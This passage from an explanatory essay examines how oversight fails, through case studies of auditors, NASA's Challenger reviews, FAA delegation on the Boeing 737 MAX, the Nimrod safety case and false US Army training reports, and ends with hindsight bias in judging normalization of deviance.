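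Bonner and Majors (2025) provide better evidence in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*. They studied worksheets on which auditors rate the risks of error in a client's accounts. Some audit firms hand out these worksheets with last year's ratings and evidence already filled in. In the experiment, 111 staff auditors from several firms read about a client and rated 19 risk factors, 14 of which had changed since the previous year. Some auditors got prefilled worksheets and others got blank ones, but all could look up last year's answers in a separate file.

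Auditors with prefilled worksheets were worse at spotting risks that had changed. An earlier study by Bonner, Majors and Ritter found the same effect, but also found that prefilled worksheets made auditors more accurate about risks that had not changed. Starting from last year's answer is therefore sensible when conditions are stable, but it makes people more likely to miss changes.

The habit was also easy to correct. When Bonner and Majors told some auditors that their firm's priority was to get the direction of each change right, and explained why, those using prefilled worksheets did about as well as those using blank ones. The experiment shows that professionals can rely too heavily on the last report even when the facts in front of them have changed. It covered a single year, so it did not test whether auditors overlook a long series of small changes.

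A second experiment with professionals is easy to misread. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) had roughly 80 senior auditors from two Big Four accounting firms judge the risk of fraud at a company. The company's controller, who supervised its accounts, had chosen an aggressive estimate of warranty costs. Some auditors also learned that the controller had broken a minor company rule by giving old marketing items to employees. They rated the risk at 4.66 on average on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 4.59 among auditors told the controller had kept the rule.

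Rose and colleagues also put 134 controllers and executive MBA students in the controller's position. Those who broke the minor rule were no more likely to misreport earnings afterward, and they were less likely to do so when the chief financial officer was harsh and aggressive. So the auditors may have been right to ignore the gifts, even though the gifts look like a first small step toward fraud. A reviewer who treated every small lapse as the start of a decline would raise many false alarms.

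None of these experiments tested regulators, who often see even less of the work than auditors do. Bonner and Majors describe this problem for inspectors who check audits for the US audit regulator. An inspector may notice that an audit team has overlooked a change in the wider economy, because such a change affects many companies at once. To find a missed change at one particular client, she might have to redo most of the team's risk assessment, which she doesn't have time to do.

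## How overseers come to depend on the people they oversee

An inspector who has no time to redo an audit team's work must rely on what the team tells her. NASA's senior managers were in the same position with the shuttle. The agency tried to protect them by putting every launch through several rounds of deliberately hostile questioning, but O-ring damage still passed these reviews for four years.

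### Secrecy that nobody intends

Vaughan's explanation is structural secrecy, which *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* traces to ordinary features of any large organization. People in one department cannot see what another is doing. Specialists use words that outsiders misread, as the commission members misread "waiver". Technology changes faster than a manager with other duties can follow.

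Sharing information more widely can make matters worse. If a rule requires every report to go to everyone, the reports pile up and people stop reading them. A summary is quicker to read, but it leaves out whatever its author considered minor, and the reader can't tell what is missing.

The shuttle was an extreme case because it had so many parts. Vaughan gives the number as 60 million in this article and 60,000 in a later one. Even at the lower figure, a reviewer who spent one minute on each part would need 1,000 hours. Reviewers therefore relied on briefings from the engineers who did the work. They also had less experience of their own than reviewers had during the Apollo program, when NASA did most of the work itself and even top administrators stayed close to the hardware. For the shuttle, NASA relied on contractors, and many of its engineers spent their time on the paperwork of supervising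 them.

### The flight readiness review

NASA called its rounds of questioning the flight readiness review. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, it had four levels, numbered from IV at the bottom to I at the top. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. At Level III, project managers at Marshall and at the Johnson Space Center in Houston reviewed the contractors' work, and Marshall's managers also had to satisfy their center director. The shuttle program manager in Houston ran Level II. At Level I, the head of space flight at headquarters chaired a conference of senior officials about two weeks before launch.

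The reviewers included people from outside the project whose job was to find flaws in the engineers' analysis. When they found one, the engineers dealt with it before the next level of review. Vaughan points out the irony that each round of criticism added supporting evidence to the original recommendation to fly. The reviews rarely delayed a launch over a technical problem.

Much of this added confidence was justified. If a reviewer spots a faulty valve and the engineers replace it, the next reviewer should be more confident. But engineers could also answer an objection with an argument, such as why a damaged O-ring would still seal. The next reviewer then saw a question that someone had already answered, and she had no evidence of her own to reopen it with.

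Four reviews add little more protection than one if they all start from the same analysis. Suppose each review has a 50% chance of catching a mistaken assumption. If all four teams work independently from the raw data, they all miss it about 6% of the time. If the last three teams see only charts based on that assumption, all four can miss it nearly 50% of the time.

Vaughan found that the case for launch also shrank as it moved up, from thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level to two pages and ten minutes at the top review. Only the engineers closest to the boosters worked with the damaged O-rings and the raw test results. They often disagreed among themselves, but they had to reach a consensus before recommending a launch, so senior managers heard one view. By the top review, the presentation also left out the contradictory data and the remaining uncertainty.

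Jesse Moore, who chaired the top review, later recalled a briefing from July 1985. It concerned the April flight on which a nozzle joint's primary ring had never sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident compared his account with the record:

| What the record showed | What Moore remembered hearing |
|---|---|
| The primary ring lost 0.171 inches, when a February review had projected at most 0.070. The secondary lost 0.032, when the projection was 0.004. | The primary ring had eroded, and the secondary by 10 or 12% |
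| NASA had already used the higher leak-test pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded | Raising the pressure would minimize or eliminate the erosion |
| The higher pressure probably blew holes in the putty | Nothing |
| The field joints, unlike the nozzle joints, officially had no backup seal | Nothing |

Moore left the review believing that the project had dealt with the problem. The Commission concluded that he was "not being intentionally deceived" but was "obviously misled". The 10 or 12% he remembered was probably accurate, but without the projection to compare it with, he couldn't tell that the secondary ring had lost eight times as much as engineers expected.

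More detail might not have changed his mind. A month later, headquarters received the full history of O-ring erosion and still accepted the conclusion that it was safe to fly. The same people had supplied both, and headquarters had no analysis of its own to check theirs against. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which investigated after the Commission, said the reviews were "not intended to replace engineering analysis" and could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that the project had already judged acceptable.

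Thiokol certified *Challenger*'s boosters on January 9, 1986, and the top-level review took place on January 15. By then the O-ring problem no longer appeared anywhere in the several inches of paper from all four levels of review. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the problem and that it was in the review record, but the Commission found that the record contradicted him.

Every large organization has the departments, jargon and summaries that create structural secrecy, but serious problems could still reach the top at NASA. It stopped flying to repair other faults, including a cracked fuel duct to a main engine. The problems that reached the top were those that engineers considered a clear threat. The review was therefore weakest against normalization of deviance, in which the engineers' own judgment has shifted. In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same weakness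 in reviews that had repeatedly approved flying with foam loss. It added that nobody was accountable because the process relied on everyone's signature.

### NASA's safety offices

In addition to its managers, NASA relied on safety offices at headquarters and at each center, and on an outside advisory panel. In 1990, Vaughan attributed the failure of these bodies to two conditions, which she called autonomy and interdependence.

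Autonomy means that the overseer is separate from the organization she oversees, so she cannot see much of what happens inside it. Interdependence means that each needs something from the other. An overseer who needs information, staff or money from the people she is supposed to judge will find it hard to confront them.

The internal offices suffered mainly from interdependence. Marshall's safety and reliability staff reported to the director of science and engineering, whose department developed the hardware they were checking. At Kennedy, most safety staff answered to supervisors responsible for getting shuttles ready to launch. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the whole agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

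These offices were close enough to the work to have the evidence. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality at Marshall, told investigators that the trend in the O-ring data "just jumps off the page" if the data are assembled properly. But nobody had done so, and his office was losing people while the number of flights increased. No safety representative took part in the teleconference on the eve of the *Challenger* launch, because nobody thought to invite one.

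One safety official even helped reduce the information that overseers received. Until 1983, project managers had to report all problems and trends in flight-critical hardware to the program manager in Houston. Martin Raines, the safety director at Johnson, then proposed limiting the reports mainly to parts that several projects shared or that joined one project's hardware to another's. He later explained that the old requirements were unproductive once the shuttle was operational. Marshall's monthly lists of open problems went to many people in 1984 and 1985, but only one copy went to Houston, to an engineer in flight control. Like the school inspector who gave up her visits, Raines made a change that saved work and did no visible harm at the time.

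The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was an autonomous outside body that Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Its members, nine at most, could criticize NASA more freely than Marshall's own staff could. The panel looked into the shuttle's brakes, tires, landing gear and even the rocket motor's nozzles, but the Commission found no sign that it ever examined the booster joint. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the panel inspected infrequently, and that NASA's engineers brought a problem to its attention only if they considered it serious.

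The panel was not fully independent. Up to four of its members could come from NASA, and its staff were NASA employees. Vaughan argued that the mutual dependence of Congress and NASA weakened the panel's efforts to make NASA comply when it was reluctant.

Moving an overseer further outside the organization tends to reduce interdependence, but it increases autonomy, and moving her inside does the reverse. NASA had both kinds of overseer. The external panel could have made up for the internal offices' lack of power only if those offices had told it where to look, but they hadn't recognized the trend themselves.

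### The silence of safety staff

The *Challenger* commission wanted safety oversight to be independent of the shuttle program, and NASA later created a headquarters safety office. But in 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that safety staff at NASA's centers still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Most of NASA's safety managers thought central funding would make them independent. Thirteen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA still had not introduced central funding.

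In 1996 NASA began handing most shuttle operations to a single contractor. The contractor would provide "oversight" of the work, while NASA kept "insight" into it through reviews and statistics. NASA dropped tens of thousands of inspections its own staff had been required to make, and lost much of its technical expertise in safety. The advisory panel reviewed the change that November and found it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the program was using past success to justify accepting more risk.

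When the Board began its work in 2003, NASA told it that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. The Board expected to find safety staff deeply involved in the readiness reviews, the Mission Management Team and the analysis of the foam strike. It found that they had been largely silent and had often accepted serious risks without supporting evidence. A manager who saw safety staff at a meeting and heard no objection could easily take their silence for approval, but people who lack the money to run their own tests have little to say when the engineers present theirs.

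### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lacks the staff to do all of its checks, so it delegates some of them to employees of aircraft manufacturers. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives, and the company paid them. They reviewed test plans, witnessed tests and decided whether parts of a design met FAA rules. They also inspected finished aircraft and issued some of the airworthiness certificates that aircraft needed before delivery. Roughly 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegation program, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

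The FAA delegated more work to Boeing over the course of certifying the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Early in the project, the FAA delegated 28 of its 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard the two planes.

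In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. Boeing made the software much more powerful after its first safety assessment:

| | First assessed | As flown |
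|---|---|---|
| When it could act | At high speed | At high and low speed |
| What set it off | A steep nose angle together with high acceleration | A steep nose angle alone, measured by one sensor |
| Largest single movement of the stabilizer | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

If the one sensor failed, MCAS could now push the nose down in ordinary flight, and do so again each time the pilots corrected it.

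The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known. On March 30, 2016, the day Boeing's managers approved the expansion to low speeds, Mark Forkner, the company's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, with the weaker version in mind. Forkner said he had not yet known about the expansion, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. There may therefore have been structural secrecy within Boeing as well as between Boeing and the FAA.

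Some of the people checking for the FAA did see danger. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effects of faulty sensor data. Boeing did not make adequate design changes, and the concerns did not reach the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Representatives who knew of this test did not report it to the FAA either.

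In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of representatives said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA and attributes it to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The report argues that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the system of rules was broken.

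The crashes show that compliance was poor evidence of safety. They are weaker evidence that delegation was to blame, because the four-second assumption came from federal guidelines, and FAA engineers might have relied on it too if they had done all the work themselves. The stronger argument against delegation is that Boeing's representatives had evidence against the design that FAA engineers never saw.

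### Delegation after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf. It also required manufacturers to disclose the details of systems like MCAS, and banned managers from interfering with the FAA's representatives. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022.

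In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that held the panel in place. The next month, an expert group set up under the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reorganized its delegation program in ways that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate, especially through salaries and the rankings that determined who was laid off first.

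The FAA nevertheless began to return some of the work. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA could then compare Boeing's findings with its own, since both would be checking similar aircraft from the same factory. If Boeing regularly found fewer faults, the FAA would have a reason to ask why.

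### The case for delegation

Delegation has serious arguments in its favor. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Even with the money, the FAA would struggle to hire people who understood a new aircraft as well as its designers. An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reviewed the system in January 2020 and recommended improving delegation rather than ending it. Flying also became much safer in the two decades before the MAX crashes, while the FAA was delegating a great deal.

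Overseers also learn more when they are close to the work. At NASA, Leon Ray recognized the danger in the booster joint in 1977 because Marshall still had engineers who could challenge Thiokol's analysis. At Boeing, the representative who worried about MCAS was an insider, and an FAA official working only from documents might never have thought of the problem. Both people saw the danger, but their warnings did not stop the designs from flying.

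People close to the work are more useful to an overseer if they can safely disagree. Vaughan compared NASA with American air traffic control, which was also short of money but mostly stayed safe. Controllers had a union and, from the 1990s, a legal right to a say in new technology. When a new control room near Boston left them too far apart to hear one another, they argued with managers and got the room redesigned. She studied only four facilities, and controllers find out about a bad layout within hours, while a flaw in a rocket joint can stay hidden for years. Still, the comparison suggests that being close to the work need not stop people from speaking up.

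### Keeping a delegated check meaningful

The 737 MAX case suggests that representatives need to be able to take a concern straight to the regulator, even if the company believes the concern has been resolved. Boeing's managers could decide that the 2016 concerns about MCAS needed no further action, and the FAA had no chance to disagree. Reporting every concern would create a lot of paperwork, which was part of NASA's problem, so the representatives would have to say which concerns they would still defend.

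A regulator also needs to know when a design she has assessed changes. The final version of MCAS could move the stabilizer four times as far as the version first assessed. If Boeing had returned to the original assessment after each change, the FAA's engineers would have had an obvious reason to review the system again.

A regulator should redo some of the manufacturer's work herself, choosing which parts without consulting the company. Suppose the company's staff approve 100 items and she rechecks ten at random. If 20 of the approvals are wrong, she has a 90% chance of finding at least one. If five are wrong, the chance is 42%, and if only one is wrong, it is 10%. Random checks are therefore a good way to discover that standards have slipped generally, but a poor way to find one dangerous system. To find one, she has to pick out whatever is new, has changed or could cause a crash by itself,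 and she needs her own engineers who can recognize it.

Finally, someone independent must be able to say no. In 2002 a task force proposed that NASA divide the authority to launch into three "keys", held by the agency, its contractor and an independent safety office. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this solution imperfect, but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch. Such an office would also need its own budget. If the shuttle program paid the office's staff, they could still refuse to approve a launch, but the program would decide whether they had jobs the following year.

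## How safety documents and reports lose their content

Even a safety office with its own budget would learn about most of the work from documents. A document can keep its signatures and reassuring conclusion long after the evidence behind it has weakened. This happened to the safety case for a British surveillance aircraft and to training reports in the US Army.

### What a safety case contains

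The documented argument that engineers call a safety case has three parts, which the safety consultancy Adelard names claim, argument and evidence.

For the school refrigerator, the claim might be that the stored food is safe to eat. The evidence would be the daily log and a certificate showing that someone had checked the thermometer. The argument would be that harmful bacteria grow slowly at 5°C or below, and the log shows the refrigerator stayed in that range.

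A safety case can become invalid even if nobody changes its text. For example, a school kitchen's safety case for its fridge may rely on a thermometer that was last certified four years ago and may have drifted since. It may also assume that the cook opens the fridge door only a few times a day, which stops being true when the school starts serving breakfast. An inspector who checks only that the kitchen has a temperature log and a calibration certificate will miss both problems.

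People can also weaken the case as they update it. Suppose the first version lists a worn door seal as an open item, to be replaced in the summer. If someone copies the list into each new version, after a few years the worn seal will look like part of the form rather than a repair nobody has made. Starting from the conclusion is even worse, because a person who has to write a document showing that the refrigerator is safe will look for evidence that it is and has little reason to look for evidence against it.

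Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls similar complaints from an earlier British inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave also recommends a list of safety case traps to avoid, written by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "apologetic safety case", which explains why something that doesn't quite work is acceptable, so that nobody has to redesign it. Thiokol's arguments for flying with eroded O-rings would fit that description.

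### The Nimrod

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), in 1969. On September 2, 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people aboard. The fire had started in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find the broader causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The aircraft's makers had created this danger by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a cooling system to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refueling equipment in about 1989. In a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave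 said that the Nimrods' fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm, and he called this normalization of deviance.

In September 2002 the Ministry of Defence began to require safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod safety case had started the year before. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built the aircraft, did the first two phases. The ministry's own Nimrod project team did the third, and the defense technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took until 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss had no part in it, and very few of them knew the safety case existed.

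Haddon-Cave writes in the review's executive summary (republished by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*) that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". For many of these, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. The two groups overlapped, so between 40% and 70% of the hazards were in at least one of them. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified.

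### Who signed, and what they had read

BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified, and gave the impression that it had finished the task properly. He later said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, and it signed without reading BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and then signed without reading any of the reports. Anyone who saw both signatures would have assumed that two organizations had properly checked BAE's work.

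The project team then had to deal with the remaining hazards itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in that bay "improbable". In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the burst should have been a "wake up call", but the finished safety case still did not treat the duct as a serious danger.

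*The Nimrod Review* attributes much of the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as a formality. They were also short of time and money. According to the review, the ministry's logistics organization had set out to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and this distracted people from airworthiness.

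Unlike the FAA officials who never received Boeing's test results, the Nimrod's overseers had the evidence and missed the open hazards only because nobody checked it. If 40% of the hazards were open, an adviser who picked five at random and asked how BAE had dealt with each would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one open.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. It probably would have, but competent engineers might also have thought a fire unlikely. BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This was a fair point about the source of the fuel, because most of the wreckage disappeared and Haddon-Cave himself thought a leaking coupling possible. But the hazards were still open in the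 safety case, whatever caused the fire.

Structural secrecy explains only part of this. Some people at BAE knew what was missing and chose not to mention it, and Haddon-Cave significantly criticized eight individuals at the three organizations for their part in the safety case. The silence at BAE would not have mattered much if the project team or QinetiQ had read the reports.

### More training than days

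In the US Army, many people who received false reports knew the reports were false. Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, retired officers working at the US Army War College, describe how this came about in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015). In 2002, Wong had calculated that higher headquarters required 297 days of training from company commanders, who had only 256 days available for it. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing to deploy could complete all their mandatory training and paperwork.

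A commander could not just report that her soldiers had missed sexual assault prevention training because they were busy, so units found ways to certify training they had not done. One captain described squads of nine in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that every member had a certificate. Another said his unit had gathered its platoons around the radio, told them "Don't touch girls", and counted this as the quarter's sexual assault prevention training.

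The practice extended well beyond training. Officers signed forms giving dates for counseling sessions that had never taken place, and were careful to avoid weekend dates. In one brigade, the commander's weekly situation report was due on Friday, so the battalions reported on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday, which meant the companies had to describe events that had not happened yet.

Wong and Gerras attribute officers' ease with false reporting to "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time she signs a false form, but less so after signing many. Calling the practice "checking the box" and doing it on a screen rather than face to face also make it feel less like a moral choice. This is close to normalization of deviance, except that the standard the officers departed from was the accuracy of the report itself.

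Many officers said they bent the truth only about trivial things, but they did not agree on what was trivial. Some saw no need to report a weapon fired by accident if nobody was hurt, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline. One captain changed a lieutenant's recorded distance from a bomb blast in a report on possible brain injury because he feared headquarters would evacuate the lieutenant and leave the platoon without a leader.

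### Why superiors accepted the reports

Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they knew much of their data was wrong. "Nobody believes the data," one said. Another had filed inaccurate reports himself when he served in a unit.

Superiors had practical reasons to accept inaccurate compliance reports. One officer said the Army had no system for tracking compliance. Accepting the figures also let staff finish their briefings and answer Congress on time. A superior who sent a report back could not expect the unit to meet every requirement, because there weren't enough days in the year. She would have had to tell the unit which requirements to drop, then explain that choice to whoever had imposed them. Junior officers also had a reason to misreport, since a commander who truthfully reported 85% compliance would look worse than colleagues who all reported 100%.

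Reports like these are almost worthless as evidence. If half of all units have done a course and report it as complete, but 95% of the rest also report it as complete, a report of completion raises the chance that a unit has done the course from 50% to only about 51%. The few reports of failure would all be true, and a superior would learn much more from them.

### How far to trust the Army study

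Wong and Gerras based their account on discussions with "scores" of officers and some civilians. They spoke to captains at two Army posts, majors at a third, staff officers at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. They do not say exactly how many people they spoke to, how they chose them, or how many admitted to false reporting. Their claim that Army officers lie "in the routine performance of their duties" may well be true, but the discussions cannot show how many do so or how often.

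The officers usually began the discussions with denials, and hints of dishonesty emerged after about 20 minutes. Some may have said what the researchers seemed to expect. But they had little to gain by inventing stories that made them look dishonest, and several of the stories are very specific.

The count of training days is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. If the required training takes longer than the time available, units cannot all have done it as the rules require. Wong's count was 13 years old by 2015, but the inspector general's findings were more recent and did not come from him.

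Wong and Gerras's study is weaker evidence that reporting gradually became less accurate. They argue, plausibly, that officers now have far more to certify than their predecessors did, but they also quote a 1970 War College study that called inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army". An overseer who compared reports from 2015 with those from earlier decades might have found them about equally unreliable.

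### Signs that people are reporting for form

The Nimrod project team and QinetiQ did not know how much of the safety case was missing, but they could have found out by reading it. The Army's senior staff already knew their data were poor, so more information would not have solved their problem. Even so, both cases showed some of the same signs.

| Sign | Nimrod | US Army |
|---|---|---|
| People report work as complete when it can't be | BAE presented its work as finished with 40% of hazards open | Units reported full compliance when the required training did not fit into the year |
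| The conclusion doesn't follow the evidence | The team rated the fire hazard tolerable despite a burst duct on another aircraft | Ratings of partner forces followed the American units' own deployment dates |
| People who know the work don't use the document | Crews and engineers at Kinloss had mostly never heard of it | Junior officers did not know where their incident reports went |
| Checkers accept paper in place of work | The independent adviser signed without reading the reports | A printed certificate counted as a completed course |
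| Nobody can easily report bad news | People assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe | Commanders could seldom admit that they had missed a requirement |

American commanders regularly rated the readiness of the foreign units they worked with. A colonel explained that the ratings fell when a new American unit arrived and rose again as it prepared to leave. Real progress could explain the rise, but not why the ratings fell every time a new commander took over.

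An overseer can look for these signs without knowing the true state of the aircraft or the training. She can spot impossible compliance by adding up the hours that all the requirements would take, as Wong did. She can test whether a conclusion follows the evidence by finding an event that should have changed it, such as the burst duct, and asking what people revised afterward.

None of these signs proves that a report is false. A unit with a manageable workload may honestly report full compliance, and the conclusion of a sound aircraft's safety case should stay the same. Soldiers may also take a useful course and never look at the certificate again. The signs are more useful for deciding which reports to check.

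### The reply from supporters

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" if people use them properly. The main alternative is for regulators to write detailed rules. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides the British armed forces, explains that regulators used to write such rules in response to accidents and could not keep them up to date with new technology. A safety case instead makes the operator, who understands the system best, responsible for finding the dangers. Lord Cullen supported this approach after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. He wanted operators to use safety cases to show themselves that their work was safe, as part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator.

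The Nimrod case partly supports this view. BAE's analysis identified the fire hazard that proved fatal and gave it a number, so the method brought the danger to the attention of people who could have acted on it. A regulator checking the aircraft against a list of rules might never have thought of it.

Supporters of safety cases can always say that the ones that failed were bad ones, but to defend the method they need to show that ordinary organizations can regularly produce good ones. The record on that is less encouraging. Witnesses at Lord Cullen's rail inquiry complained about outside consultants, unnecessary detail and shallow audits, and his report came out in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began. A second Nimrod safety case was also expensive, with consultants' fees of more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

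### What later guidance changed

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write safety cases themselves, keep them short and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010 as an independent regulator. The authority's *RA1205 Issue 8* now requires a "live" safety case that links its claim to cited evidence through an explicit argument. The case covers how people operate the aircraft as well as its design.

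Ministry of Defence guidance has a section on reviewing assumptions and another on what to do if a safety case concludes that the system is not safe enough. The second section is important because a safety case is evidence of safety only if it could have reached the opposite conclusion.

The new name did not catch on, and the authority's manual still calls the documents safety cases and defines them as making a compelling case that an aircraft is safe. In the manual, the authority also acknowledges that safety cases have all too often stored evidence without connecting it to the claim. Whitehead, Jun and Waterson, who studied RAF personnel in 2010–11 and again in 2016, found that a "can-do" culture, normalized rule-breaking and a shortage of safety expertise had held back change soon after the review, but that leadership, publicity and training had helped.

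Wong and Gerras recommended that the US Army have fewer requirements, with senior leaders deciding which ones matter. They also wanted the Army to check minor requirements by sampling or auditing, and to save officers' signatures for serious matters. They asked leaders to accept 85% compliance in some areas. If leaders did this and officers started to tell the truth, the reported figures would fall even if soldiers were training as much as before. An overseer who saw only the figures could easily mistake the drop for a decline in training.

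## Whether the slide can be seen only in hindsight

Haddon-Cave examined the Nimrod safety case because an aircraft had exploded. Accidents also prompted the shuttle and 737 MAX investigations, so most of the evidence for normalization of deviance comes from people who already knew the outcome.

### The skeptic's argument

Suppose a thousand organizations each accept some anomaly, and one of them has an accident. Investigators go to that one and find years of accepted anomalies. They might have found the same at the other 999, but they didn't look there. Knowing about the accident also changes how they read the files, so a memo that was one of hundreds when its author sent it now stands out as a warning of the disaster.

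The label "normalization of deviance" can also fit almost any decision. Engineers who learn that a limit was too strict relax it, and they are often right. People credit such a decision to experience unless something goes wrong, and only then call it normalization of deviance. Because the label depends on the outcome, it can't be used to predict the outcome.

Vaughan accepts part of this, writing that organizational failures are "typically defined in retrospect". Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, admit that the concept's "full evidentiary record only ever exists after the failure it predicts". They chose their three historical disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure.

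### How much hindsight distorts

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's sense of how likely it was. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, he had students read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He gave each of four groups a different ending to the war and did not tell a fifth group how it ended. All the students then used the account to estimate how likely each ending had been.

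| Ending | Average estimate from students who did not know the ending | Average estimate from students who believed this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Only one of these endings can have happened, so at least three groups saw signs of something that never occurred. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still gave inflated estimates of its likelihood.

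Hindsight also affects how people judge precautions. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for protection against a possible flood. About three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants learned that the city had declined to pay and a flood had followed, and most of them judged the city negligent.

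A related error is outcome bias, or judging a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described a doctor's decision to operate, keeping the stated risk of death the same each time. People rated the decision worse if the patient had died. NASA staff made the reverse mistake when they rated a lucky manager almost as highly as a successful one.

These experiments are a good reason to distrust an investigator who says that a warning was obvious. But hindsight cannot change a document written and dated beforehand, such as the memo Boisjoly sent six months before the *Challenger* accident. Selection is the harder problem, because one alarming memo is weak evidence until somebody counts the alarming memos that were not followed by an accident.

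### Thirty-three papers

The amount of research on the subject might seem to answer the skeptic. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases and found 147 papers on the normalization of deviance or risk. They kept 33 that dealt with safety in dangerous industries, 14 of them in healthcare.

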